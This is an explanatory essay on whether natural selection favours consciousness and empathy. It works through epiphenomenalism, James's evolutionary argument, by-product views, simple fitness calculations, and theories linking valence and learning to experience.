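# Whether evolution favours consciousness and empathy, and whether less conscious agents would outcompete humans

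## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some philosophers and novelists have worried that consciousness, meaning experience such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bad tooth, will not last under competition. They argue that feeling uses resources and that competition removes traits that use resources, so agents that feel less will eventually replace us. A similar argument applies to empathy, since an animal that stops to help a rival loses time and food to one that walks past.

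The novelist Peter Watts, in *Notes and References*, an essay at the back of his novel *Blindsight*, calls self-awareness "slow and expensive" compared with nonconscious processing and asks whether its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the idea to the far future, with scenarios of rich and inventive societies in which nobody feels anything. Watts hopes that consciousness is beneficial on balance, and thinks it probably is, but he points out that its survival so far proves little. Inferring fitness from survival would have shown, a thousand years ago, that the dodo was fit to survive, but selection takes time and luck plays a part.

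The claim and the reply run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Did consciousness and empathy pay in the past, so that animals with them left more descendants than animals without them?
2. Do they pay now, in the conditions in which people and other animals actually live?
3. Would they pay among agents built differently from animals?

Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, use feathers to show how a trait's past and present functions can differ. Dinosaurs had feathers before birds had powered flight. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, and their wing feathers may now serve for display or for controlling body heat. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, which shows that a trait can be an excellent solution for one kind of body and irrelevant to another. This matters because nearly all the biological evidence concerns animals, while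 the fear that less conscious agents will outcompete humans is largely about successors that are not animals.

### Consciousness, and what "less conscious" could mean

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The fear that less conscious agents would outcompete humans is about this kind of consciousness, and "consciousness" on its own will mean this kind. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone feels it. For example, a driver who sees brake lights ahead can slow down, mention the lights to her passenger and decide to leave at the next exit, so the information is access-conscious. How the red looks to her is the phenomenal part. A car's software might pass the same detection to its brakes, route planner and voice system,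 but whether the car felt anything would still be an open question.

Fitch and colleagues warn that the distinction is conceptual, and that the two may turn out to be aspects of a single biological phenomenon. If the two can occur separately, competition could in principle remove the feeling and keep the useful flow of information; otherwise, an agent that lost the feeling would lose the usefulness too.

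Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. A warm bath has positive valence, and a stubbed toe has negative valence. Whether valence always involves feeling is disputed. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) describes two accounts that the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes. On the hedonic account, valence is a felt quality of experience, so unpleasantness is always felt. On the representational account, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is for the organism, and it could guide behaviour without any feeling. If the representational account is right, an agent could avoid damage as reliably as humans do without ever feeling pain.

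"Less conscious" is also ambiguous. An agent could be less conscious than a human by having fewer conscious states, poorer ones, or none. The term does not refer here to how awake an agent is. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, illustrate the first two possibilities. They deny seeing objects in the affected part of the visual field but still respond to them. On the usual interpretation, they have fewer conscious states than other people because they process some visual information without experiencing it. Some researchers suspect that these patients do see the objects, but only dimly, which would make their visual experience poorer rather than absent. On both interpretations, they still have the usual conscious experiences of sounds, pains and moods.

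The bleakest versions of the fear are about agents with no experience at all. Philosophers' extreme example is the zombie, an imagined being that matches a person in body and behaviour but feels nothing. But the argument that consciousness uses up resources may show only that agents would do better with fewer or poorer experiences. An agent plausibly does better when it stops attending to every step of a familiar task, but a further argument is needed to show that it would do better still with no experience of anything.

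### Empathy, and agents that follow rules

Empathy covers at least three things. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it, as when a father's stomach lurches at the sight of his daughter falling off a swing. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels without necessarily sharing it. A nurse nearby uses it when she sees how the girl is holding her wrist and works out, while staying calm, that she is in pain and frightened. Empathic concern is the motive of a stranger who comes over to help because the girl needs help.

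Cognitive empathy and concern for others often occur together, but they don't have to. A confidence trickster has to be good at cognitive empathy, but concern for his victims would stop him from cheating them.

An agent can have experiences without having empathy. A psychopath, who feels little or nothing at other people's distress, still feels his own toothache. Whether empathy requires experience depends on the kind of empathy. Affective empathy requires it because it is by definition a feeling, but an agent might have cognitive empathy, and work out that a person is frightened, without feeling anything. Empathic concern requires experience if being moved to help means feeling an urge, but perhaps not if it means only a standing disposition to help those in need.

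A rule-following agent's conduct toward others comes from rules or learned policies, not from feeling. One example is a program that refunds every customer whose parcel arrives late. Another is a judge who feels no sympathy for a claimant but awards damages because the statute requires it. The judge is certainly conscious, but the term itself does not specify whether an agent has any experience.

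Losing empathy and losing consciousness are therefore different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A world run by psychopaths would still be full of conscious experience, even if that experience was grim, but there might be none in a world run by machines, even if they behaved courteously.

### Fitness, and the reasons a trait can exist

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment, relative to its rivals. A type that leaves two surviving offspring per parent does well among rivals that leave one but badly among rivals that leave three. Thick fur raises fitness in the Arctic and lowers it in the Sahara. Whether feeling is a handicap therefore depends on the environment and the rivals.

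Biologists also use absolute measures of fitness. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle, and relative fitness as proportional to the expected fraction of the next generation that descends from a type. Displacement depends on relative fitness, because a type can grow in number and still become a smaller share of the population if others multiply faster.

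That a trait exists does not show that it raised fitness. Biologists distinguish several histories:

- An **adaptation** spread because it raised fitness. Wings that generate lift are the standard sort of case.
- A **by-product**, or spandrel, exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and haemoglobin spread because it carries oxygen.
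- An **exaptation** is a trait that took on a useful role for which it did not originally spread. Feathers may have spread first because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly.
- **Drift** is change by chance, as when a trait becomes common in a small population because a few individuals happened to survive a hard winter.

Any of these could be true of consciousness. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes a view on which consciousness has no direct adaptive value and has persisted either by chance or as a by-product of something useful, such as a complex brain. The paper adopts the opposite view, that consciousness does something for the animal, but only as a working hypothesis from which researchers can derive testable predictions. Mikhalevich adds that if valence helped animals choose well, and valence and consciousness belong to one trait, then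 consciousness was part of what helped them. But if the two are separate traits, consciousness may be a by-product of selection for valence.

How a trait evolved affects how easily competition could remove it. A by-product of a useful trait persists as long as the two are linked, even if it contributes nothing itself, and in animals that link may be unbreakable. An agent built differently might have the useful trait without that link. This is one reason the answer could differ between animals and other agents.

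Biologists usually take it as a sign of adaptation when a trait is complex and needs many resources to build and maintain, since such a trait would be unlikely to arise and persist without some benefit. If consciousness needs many resources, less conscious agents could save them by doing without it, but its persistence is also some reason to think that it is useful, at least in animals. If it needs few, those agents would save little. Mikhalevich cautions that nobody yet has the independent evidence needed to say that consciousness is resource-intensive, or even complex, and she suspects that it seems complex partly because we value our own experience so highly.

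### What a cost of one per cent does

For all that, the argument from cost has real force, and a small calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose a large population contains feelers and non-feelers in equal numbers. They are alike in every other way, but feelers have 1% lower fitness. In the standard model that Smith and colleagues present, a type's expected share of the next generation is

new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population).

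Give the non-feelers a fitness of 1 and the feelers 0.99. The average at the start is 0.995, and the feelers' share slips from 50% to about 49.75%. The average then changes a little in every generation, which makes the shares tedious to follow. The odds, meaning the number of feelers for each non-feeler, are much easier. Divide the equation for feelers by the equation for non-feelers and the average cancels, leaving

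new odds = old odds × 0.99.

The odds begin at 1, so after *n* generations they are 0.99 to the power *n*. The feelers' share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. It is about 27% after 100 generations, 12% after 200, and 0.65% after 500, when the odds are 0.0066. Biologists measure selection in much the same way when they compete strains of microbes in the laboratory. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines the strength of selection between a mutant and an ordinary strain by how the ratio of their frequencies changes over time.

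If the disadvantage is only 0.1%, the feelers still fall to the same level, but it takes about 5,000 generations. People who find the argument persuasive therefore think they only have to show that feeling is a steady and lasting disadvantage, even if it is a small one.

The argument depends partly on the equal start, though. If non-feelers began as a single mutant, they would probably die out by chance before selection could favour them. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out that a new mutant with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*, on simple assumptions about how offspring numbers vary. With a 1% advantage, about 98 in 100 such mutants would disappear. The argument therefore requires non-feelers to arise many times or arrive in large numbers.

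A type can also grow in number while its share of the population shrinks. If non-feelers increase by 1.5% per generation, feelers with 1% lower fitness still increase by almost 0.5%. After 500 generations there are about eleven times as many feelers as at the start, but they make up only 0.65% of a much larger population. No biological population grows without limit, though, and once space or food runs short, a type that keeps losing share will also fall in number.

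The result also depends on three assumptions about the cost itself.

One condition for natural selection is that the difference between animals that feel and animals that don't is heritable. If that difference depended only on upbringing, animals that feel nothing could leave more young, but those young would be as likely to feel as any others, so the proportion of animals that feel would not change.

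Another is a constant environment. Smith and colleagues give the example of an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or lie dormant. In a constant environment, the best strategy is for every seed to germinate. But if occasional droughts prevent germinating seeds from leaving offspring, a plant whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first drought. Feeling could similarly be a disadvantage in most generations and still spread. Suppose feelers are 1% worse off than non-feelers in nine generations out of ten and 10% better off in the tenth, when something unfamiliar happens. Observing only the ordinary generations would suggest that feelers will die out, but the ratio of feelers to non-feelers rises by about half a per cent every ten generations. If feelers start as half the population, they make up 56% of it after 500 generations.

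Rivals are part of the environment too. In frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it is, so the feelers' multiplier of 0.99 could change as they become rare. It might rise above 1, which would stop their decline, or it might fall further.

The last assumption is that no advantage elsewhere in the life cycle offsets the feelers' disadvantage. Fitness over a generation is the product of components such as the chance of surviving to adulthood and the number of young each adult produces. If 1% fewer feelers reach adulthood but those that do raise 2% more young, their relative fitness is 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098. Feelers are still less likely to reach adulthood, but after 500 generations they make up more than 99% of the population.

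## Whether natural selection can act on experience

The calculation used a fitness of 0.99 for feelers, which assumes that feeling affects how many young an animal leaves. A trait can affect this only by changing what the animal does, how its body works or how much energy it uses. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that experience has any effects. If they are right, experience has never helped or hindered an animal's survival, and an agent would gain nothing simply by lacking it.

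### The view that feelings do nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience but experience has no effect on behaviour. It won followers in the 1870s, when physiologists were extending the idea of the reflex from the spinal cord to the whole brain. A frog without its head still twitches its legs when someone puts acid on its skin, though it probably feels nothing. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued that the human brain is a more elaborate mechanism of the same sort. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which does not help drive it.

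On this view, when a cook touches a hot pan, the burn sets off activity in her nerves and brain that pulls her hand away. That activity also produces pain, but the pain has no effects. Brain activity, not the pain, causes the annoyance that follows. The philosopher and psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that, if this view were true, someone who knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain every erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning a single thought.

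*Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) sets out a modern argument for the same conclusion. Every physical event seems to have a sufficient physical cause. When the cook's hand moves, the activity in her nerves and muscles is enough to move it. If her pain is something over and above that activity, it causes none of her movements unless each has two sufficient causes, as a man's death does when two bullets, each enough to kill him, hit him at once. The argument fails if the pain is some of the activity in her brain, because the pain is then one of the physical causes.

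### James's argument from pleasure and pain

James thought that pleasures and pains were evidence against epiphenomenalism. He first published the argument in *Are We Automata?* (1879). The philosopher William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, restates it in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. For the most part, what helps an animal feels pleasant and what harms it feels unpleasant.
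2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects, natural selection can explain it.
4. The view that they have effects is therefore better than the view that they have none.

Harmful experiences such as burns, wounds, hunger and exhaustion feel bad, while beneficial ones such as eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. There are exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it is harmful. James replied that the exceptions concern experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if every river ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or have nerves that could tolerate it.

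Natural selection could match pleasure to what benefits an animal, and pain to what harms it, if those feelings affect behaviour. Animals that enjoyed suffocating would then put their heads under water and, by James's estimate, live for four or five minutes. The animals that left young would be the ones that found suffocation horrible. But if feelings had no effects, an animal could enjoy suffocation while its brain kept its head above water. It could also enjoy being burned and find breathing agonising, with no effect on its survival.

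James had other evidence, but it is easier to explain away than the match between feeling and benefit. He observed that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and that it fades as an action becomes habitual. He took this as a sign that consciousness steers a brain too complicated to steer itself. An epiphenomenalist can answer that a hesitating brain is doing more, and that the extra activity produces the more intense experience.

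### The polar bear's coat and what it leaves unexplained

The standard reply comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Jackson suggested that experience comes with brain processes that help animals survive, much as a polar bear's heavy coat comes with warmth. Selection favoured a thick coat because warmth helps the bear survive in the Arctic. It never favoured the coat's weight, which slows the bear down but spread because it came with the warmth.

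He also argued that activity in the brain could produce both pain and the withdrawal that pain seems to cause. He compared this to a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back John Wayne's head, although the film and the projector produce both images.

This explains how a useless trait could spread, but James was asking why feelings match benefits and harms. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, points out that James knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them. He thought the paralysing fear of heights was one, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. Nearly everyone, however, has the basic pleasures and pains, and these fit the circumstances in detail. A broken leg hurts more than a pulled hair in any culture, dehydration brings thirst, and a fall in blood sodium brings a craving for salt. Such complexity and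 precision point to selection, as they do in parts of the body. Biologists suspected that the pecten, an intricate structure in birds' eyes, had a function long before they had a good idea what it was. Since selection cannot have shaped feelings that do nothing, Klein concludes that epiphenomenalism is implausible.

Precision is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a by-product can be precise when the process behind it is. Blood brightens as it takes up oxygen, so its shade closely tracks its oxygen level, but selection did not favour the shade. Pain could likewise track damage closely because it accompanies a brain process that does, and refining that process would certainly have helped animals survive.

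The comparison with blood does not explain why the feeling that accompanies damage is unpleasant. James listed about ten kinds of harm. If each had an even chance of feeling good or bad, independently of the others, the chance of all ten feeling bad would be 1 in 1,024. But suppose a single law of nature ties unpleasantness to whatever brain process makes an animal avoid things. If selection makes that process respond to all ten harms, they will all feel unpleasant. The only coincidence left is that the law ties avoidance to unpleasantness rather than pleasure, which on the same assumption has a chance of 1 in 2. These odds are only illustrative, but James's evidence counts heavily against the idea that feelings attach to brain processes at random. It counts much less against an epiphenomenalist who believes in one general law, though that person still cannot explain why the law ties avoidance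 to unpleasantness.

James's side also has trouble explaining why pain repels animals and pleasure attracts them. William Robinson accepts fellow philosopher Joseph Corabi's point that if pain causes avoidance by a law of nature, the law could presumably have been different. In a world where pain attracted animals and pleasure repelled them, selection would favour animals that found food painful, and they would eat and thrive just as real animals do. Selection therefore explains why useful things feel good and harmful things hurt only if we assume that pain repels. People who identify pleasure with a brain state face a similar question, since nothing we know about neurons explains why that state is pleasure and not pain.

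Perhaps pain could not attract, because being repelled is part of finding something painful. But anyone who argues this has already rejected epiphenomenalism, based on what pain is rather than how it evolved.

William Robinson concludes that James's argument does not force anyone to give up epiphenomenalism, but that epiphenomenalists need to answer it. Jackson's main reason for holding the view was that someone could know all the physical facts and still not know what an experience is like. He later wrote in his *Postscript on Qualia* that this argument fails, and that enough physical information would, in principle, let us deduce the redness of red. The polar bear reply does not depend on that argument, and shows only that epiphenomenalism and evolution are compatible.

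### Zombies, and whether intelligence needs consciousness

If experience has no effects, a zombie that behaves exactly like a person seems at least imaginable. Flanagan and Polger, in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), defend a related claim that they call conscious inessentialism. It holds that any intelligent activity we perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness.

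Flanagan and Polger were answering the philosopher Todd Moody, who argued that the inhabitants of a zombie planet would be detectable because beings without experience would never invent words like "dreaming". Flanagan and Polger tell a story in which they do. The zombies recharge at night, and sometimes their speech centres stay active. In the morning they report the resulting events, perhaps a meeting with a cousin in a tree, and call these reports "dreams". A visitor from Earth could not tell the difference. Flanagan and Polger concede that such a history is wildly improbable, and claim only that neither logic nor the laws of nature as we know them rule it out.

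Flanagan and Polger stress that conscious inessentialism could be true of intelligence in general even if consciousness is essential to our kind of intelligence, just as feathers are essential to a pigeon's flight but not to an aeroplane's.

The same distinction bears on the biologist Richard Dawkins's question of what consciousness is for if "Claudia", an AI system he had befriended, can do so much without it. Quillette's *The Claude Delusion* (2026) answers that consciousness, unlike computation, is for survival and reproduction, and above all for getting glucose into the body. But bacteria also take in glucose, presumably without feeling anything, so this answer doesn't explain what feeling adds. If Claudia is unconscious, then some systems can converse fluently without consciousness, but it doesn't follow that animals could have evolved that ability without it.

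A zombie in the strict sense is physically identical to its conscious twin, so it eats as much, tires as quickly and has as many children. The two are therefore equally fit, and only chance could change the proportion of zombies in the population. An unconscious agent would have to differ physically from people to outcompete them.

Zack Robinson and colleagues use "zombie" more broadly, to include beings that match a person's behaviour by different means, such as a robot that behaves like a human but gives off more heat. They argue that selection would not favour either of two ways of computing the same foraging strategy if they used the same amount of energy and did not differ in any other way that affected survival. A robot might well use more or less energy than a person. The resulting difference in fitness would come from its machinery, and would be a consequence of lacking experience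 only if experience required the machinery that used more energy.

### Whether showing a function is enough

Fitch and colleagues argue that selection acts on the effects of an organism's inner states. If experience has no effects, it has no adaptive function, and selection can neither favour nor remove it. But if experience has a function that nothing else performs, there cannot be zombies, which would behave like normal animals without experiencing anything. Suppose that only the painfulness of a burn teaches an animal to avoid fires. An animal that lacked the painfulness might still pull away and cry out, but the next day it would walk straight back to the fire. It would therefore behave differently from a normal animal and would not be a zombie.

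They acknowledge that asking what consciousness is for may seem to beg the question, since philosophers use zombies to show that experience and behaviour are independent. They defend the question because they expect science to progress, as it did with life. People once thought that only a vital spark could explain life, but biologists later explained it as a collection of physical processes. The comparison is a good reason not to give up, but not evidence that experience affects behaviour.

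Evidence would have to come from cases in which experience is missing and behaviour changes. Fitch and colleagues point to disturbances of consciousness, such as schizophrenia and dementia, which disrupt behaviour. Zack Robinson and colleagues discuss complex partial seizures, during which some patients appear to lose consciousness but go on driving or playing the piano. Their behaviour is highly automatic, and they seem unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This may be because planning requires consciousness, or because the seizure stops consciousness and planning separately. Distinguishing these explanations would take a case in which experience disappeared but the brain processes behind planning stayed intact, and nobody knows how to produce one.

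Fitch and colleagues introduce a collection of papers that propose functions for consciousness, including roles in learning, valuing and coordinating with others. In *Pondering “consciousness”*, a commentary written partly with ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that these proposals, even if well supported, explain what an organism can do but not what most needs explaining, which is how and why doing it feels like anything. For all these accounts show, a mechanism that weighs hunger against danger could work without being felt. Harnad grants that feeling surely plays adaptive roles, so he is not defending epiphenomenalism.

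A biologist could show that felt processes helped animals survive without knowing why they are felt, just as Darwin showed that selection could shape inherited traits without knowing how inheritance worked. But unless we know why a process feels like something in an animal, we cannot tell whether another kind of agent, such as a machine, would feel anything when it performed the same function.

### By-products that have effects

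Experience could also have effects and still be a by-product of complex brains or a result of chance. Zack Robinson and colleagues call this the by-product or accident view. Most by-products have effects, so this view differs from epiphenomenalism, which holds that experience has none. For example, the human cortex's pinkish-grey colour affects how it reflects light, but no ancestor had more offspring because of it.

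Zack Robinson and colleagues begin with the difficulty other theories have in identifying a function that only consciousness can perform. People do much of their thinking unconsciously, and machines that appear to feel nothing perform many tasks that require a mind in humans. Those who think consciousness has a function can still claim that animals like us need it for certain tasks, even if other systems do not. Robinson and colleagues reply that evolution could then have given us the same abilities without it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every mind needs consciousness, but consciousness would still be an adaptation if only animals like us needed it. Similarly, the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in vertebrates is an adaptation even though octopuses use a different molecule.

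They also say that a plausible by-product should have no obvious use and an identifiable source. They think consciousness meets both conditions, because people disagree about its use and it may arise by natural law in any sufficiently complex brain. The disagreement is weak evidence, since it could equally reflect how little anyone knows about consciousness. They concede that nobody yet understands how the brain produces consciousness well enough to establish their view, and that consciousness may well be an adaptation.

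The most useful part of their paper here is the distinction between necessary and accidental by-products. They imagine a species whose horns help it survive but are bright white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the whiteness is accidental, animals with darker horns will eventually appear and take over. If the species can only grow white horns, the whiteness lasts as long as the horns' benefit outweighs the extra danger. Once it no longer does, selection removes the horns and the whiteness together.

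Consciousness has existed for a long time, which limits how much it could have reduced fitness if it was an accidental by-product. If animals without consciousness but with equally good brains had often arisen, even a small, steady disadvantage should have eliminated consciousness long ago. So either the disadvantage was negligible, something offset it, or such animals rarely or never appeared. If they never appeared because animal brains cannot work well without consciousness, we can't infer anything from its survival so far about agents with other kinds of brain.

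If consciousness makes no difference to fitness and spread by chance, through genetic drift, it need not have reached everyone. Zack Robinson and colleagues point out that it could vary within a population, as eye colour does, so that some people have no conscious experience. They offer this as a consequence of one version of their view and have no evidence that such people exist.

### Whether valence and experience are one trait

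These views all treat consciousness as a single trait, but James's evidence was about pleasure and pain, which have both a valence (positive or negative) and a feel. If valence can guide an animal's behaviour without being felt, selection could have matched pleasure to what is beneficial and pain to what is harmful by acting on valence alone, with the feeling as a by-product.

Mikhalevich argues that whether natural selection can act on experience depends partly on how biologists divide an organism into traits. They can group features by what an observer notices, by the common function selection favoured them for, or by what suits a research project. She examines the case for the second approach, under which a wing is one trait because selection favoured all its parts for flight.

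On that approach, two features can always occur together and still not belong to the same trait. Mikhalevich imagines that a quirk of development made every bird's feathers blue. Every wing would then be blue, but blueness would not be part of what makes wings useful. The test is whether the birds would fly worse if their feathers were another colour. They would not, so blueness is a by-product as far as flight is concerned. Hollow feather shafts are part of what makes wings useful, because heavier feathers would make flight harder.

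Even people who think that valence is always felt must pass this test by showing that being felt contributes to what valence does, and is not like the blueness of the feathers. If valence is a representation that can occur unfelt, one brain mechanism might produce both the valence and the feeling, or the two might contribute separately to a decision. Feeling could even have begun as a by-product of valence and later become useful in its own right, though Mikhalevich notes that this could not have happened if feeling had no effects.

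Sea slugs and their relatives show why the question is hard to settle by studying animals. A circuit in their nervous systems labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and prompts them to approach or withdraw. Some researchers think this circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. If they are right, this labelling, known as valence, can guide an animal without being felt. But anyone who holds that valence is always felt will conclude that these animals feel something.

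Moods that people do not notice seem to influence judgement without reaching consciousness, which would make them a more direct test, but this interpretation is also disputed. A man who snaps at his children all evening and only later realises he was anxious may have felt anxious all along without recognising it. Until someone finds a clear case of valence that works just as well without being felt, or one that stops working when the feeling goes, James's match supports the usefulness of valence more strongly than it supports the usefulness of experience.

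### What it would take to select against experience

If experience is a separate cause of behaviour, as James believed, selection can favour or remove it according to its own effects on survival and reproduction. On other views, whether experience persists depends on something else. People who identify experience with a physical process also need to say what kind of process they mean. If pain is a function, such as detecting damage and giving it priority, anything that performs that function is in pain. But if pain is a particular kind of activity in neurons, a machine could perform the same function without pain.

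| View of experience | Can experience itself affect fitness? | How competition could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effects (Jackson in 1982) | No | Only by changing or replacing the brain processes that it accompanies |
| It is a necessary by-product that has effects (Zack Robinson and colleagues) | Yes, as a cost that the useful trait outweighs | Only along with the useful trait, unless a new kind of agent has that trait without experience |
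| It is an accidental by-product or a product of chance (Zack Robinson and colleagues) | Perhaps slightly | By selection, if it has any net cost and rivals without it arise; by drift, if it has none |
| It is identical to a function | Yes, because its effects are the function's effects | Only if the function itself stops being worth its cost |
| It is identical to a particular kind of brain activity | Yes, through the effects of that activity | If another mechanism does the same work better or more cheaply |
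| It is a separable cause of behaviour (James) | Yes, through its own costs and benefits | If its costs exceed its benefits in a given environment and against given rivals |

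## What consciousness may do for an animal

If natural selection favoured consciousness, animals that had experiences must have done something better than rivals that had none. Most proposals for what they did better involve choosing between needs, learning, or coping with danger. Nervous systems clearly help animals survive by doing these things, but it is much less clear whether an animal has to feel anything to do them. If it doesn't, an unconscious agent could have the same advantages.

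### Valence as a private signal of fitness

*The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) argues that feelings evolved as a stand-in for information about an animal's own fitness, which no animal can measure. A mouse at the edge of a yard, for example, cannot work out how many descendants it will leave if it crosses, because that depends on owls it has not seen and on how other mice are faring.

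One of their examples is thirst, whose unpleasantness signals that the body is short of water and drives the animal to drink, more strongly the longer it waits. This signal is private to the animal that feels it, unlike a peacock's tail, which peahens can use as a signal but the peacock cannot. Over many generations, selection adjusted such feelings so that animals that followed them tended to survive and breed, without having to understand why water or sugar was good for them.

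Feelings could also help an animal choose between things that have little in common. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is a common currency for comparing them. Suppose the mouse expects 6 units of pleasure from seeds across the yard and 4 units of fear on the way, which makes crossing worth 2. Staying put offers 1 unit of comfort and 3 of hunger, which makes it worth −2, so the mouse crosses. If an owl calls and the fear rises to 9, crossing falls to −3 and the mouse stays. A single scale also requires fewer rules. An animal with ten needs would require 45 rules to weigh every pair, but only ten to convert each need to the same scale.

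Animals make trade-offs of this kind. Rats will put up with cold to reach tastier food. Fitch and colleagues describe an analysis by Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch, who point to hermit crabs deciding whether to leave a shell or fight for a new one. The crabs adapt their choices to circumstances, whereas nematode worms make trade-offs much more rigidly. Even bacteria make simple trade-offs as they swim towards or away from chemicals. Brown and Birch think worms and bacteria can do this without consciousness.

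An animal's flexible choices are better evidence that it compares options on a common scale than that it feels anything, because a mechanism could weigh hunger against danger without being felt, as Harnad pointed out. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* likewise notes that Cabanac's proposal does not show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

Moncoucy and colleagues accept that unconscious systems could, in principle, signal value, but argue that people come to seek pleasant experiences for their own sake, even when these don't improve fitness. Someone who eats cake wants the taste, not the stimulation of her opioid receptors, so they conclude that the experience itself must affect her behaviour. But an animal could also come to pursue an unfelt signal, by learning to repeat whatever triggered it. The argument works only if we already know that the cake-eater's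 pleasure, and not just the accompanying brain activity, keeps her eating.

### A life with too many options

The philosopher Walter Veit links valence to a particular period of evolution. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), he argues that consciousness first became worth having for animals that constantly had to choose between competing uses of their time, energy and body. He calls this problem pathological complexity. For example, an animal with an infection has to fight it or save the energy for something else, and a predator that finds an unguarded fledgling has to work out the best way to steal it.

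All organisms face some version of this problem. Veit argues that it became much worse during the Cambrian explosion, about 540 to 520 million years ago, when animals diversified rapidly and many acquired complicated bodies that they could use in many ways. These animals had to compare many possible actions quickly, and on his account they did so by how good or bad each one felt. On this view, feelings about what is good and bad came before rich sensory experience, such as seeing colours.

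de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, object that this explains the usefulness of valence and leaves out consciousness. Even if Cambrian animals needed a common scale, they may not have needed to feel anything. Veit concedes that unconscious mechanisms could have solved the problem, but he thinks that conscious valuation was more efficient and easier to evolve. de Weerd and Dung reply that he offers no evidence for this.

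Nobody has compared how efficiently an animal could weigh up many options with and without feeling. If feeling is the most efficient way, an animal that lost its feelings would choose more slowly or less well, and competition would protect consciousness. If a process without feeling works just as well, competition would favour neither.

Veit also cites an earlier burst of evolution, the Avalon explosion, about 575 million years ago. Some of the animals it produced had fairly complex senses and movements but later died out, and he suggests that they lacked a way of evaluating their options. He may be right, but evaluating options without feelings would have helped them just as much as evaluating them with feelings.

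### Learning without a fixed limit

The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the biologist Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with learning. Nearly all animals can form simple associations, as when a sea slug learns to withdraw from a touch that comes before a shock. Some animals can do far more, and Ginsburg and Jablonka call this ability unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features of it, which a young bird learning about wasps could illustrate:

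- **Compound stimuli.** The bird learns that black and yellow stripes, a buzz and a certain smell together mean a sting, even if each is harmless alone.
- **Novel stimuli.** It can learn this about a pattern that it has never met and has no inborn reaction to.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Once it fears the wasp, it can learn to fear the hole in the ground where wasps appear, and then whatever marks the hole.
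- **Trace conditioning.** It can connect a cue with an outcome even if the cue has gone by the time the outcome arrives.
- **Rapid revaluation.** If a berry that used to be good makes it sick, it soon stops looking for that berry.

The learning is "unlimited" because an animal could never exhaust the possibilities. Twenty features that are each present or absent make over a million combinations, and the animal can also link these combinations to each other. An animal that learns this way can take up new foods, hunt new prey and avoid new predators within its own lifetime, while a less capable species might need many generations to evolve the same behaviour. Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that this ability helped drive the Cambrian explosion.

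Such learning requires the bird to combine information from several senses, attend to some things and ignore others, hold information over time, evaluate what happens, and distinguish its own movements from events in the world. Birch and colleagues argue that these abilities, together with a few others such as sharing information widely within the brain, are enough for consciousness in a living organism. They therefore treat unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. An animal that has it is probably conscious, but one that lacks it may be conscious too. On present evidence, they think most vertebrates have it, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. This is partly conjecture, because researchers have usually tested the five abilities separately.

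Even if this kind of learning is a marker of experience, experience may not benefit the animal, since it could accompany the learning without contributing to it. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) go further in *Consciousness*, claiming that experience consists of the processes behind this learning, as life consists of processes such as metabolism and growth. If they are right, experience has whatever benefits those processes have, and an animal could not keep one without the other.

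Higher-order theorists, who think a state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in that state, would say that an animal could have every ability on the list and still feel nothing. Birch and colleagues limit their claim to living organisms. They allow that people might build a machine with open-ended learning but few or none of those abilities.

### Alarm, attention and self-monitoring

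Other researchers think consciousness has several functions, which evolved at different times. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, begin with what they call basic arousal, which includes pain, hunger and fear. Its function is to raise an alarm when the body is in danger.

A man who touches a hot stove pulls his hand back before he feels pain, so the pain cannot cause the movement. Newen and Montemayor argue that the pain is useful afterwards, because it keeps him away from the stove and makes him rest his hand while it heals. It also teaches him, after a single burn, to avoid whatever hurts, including things unrelated to stoves. They think unconscious learning is usually slower and narrower.

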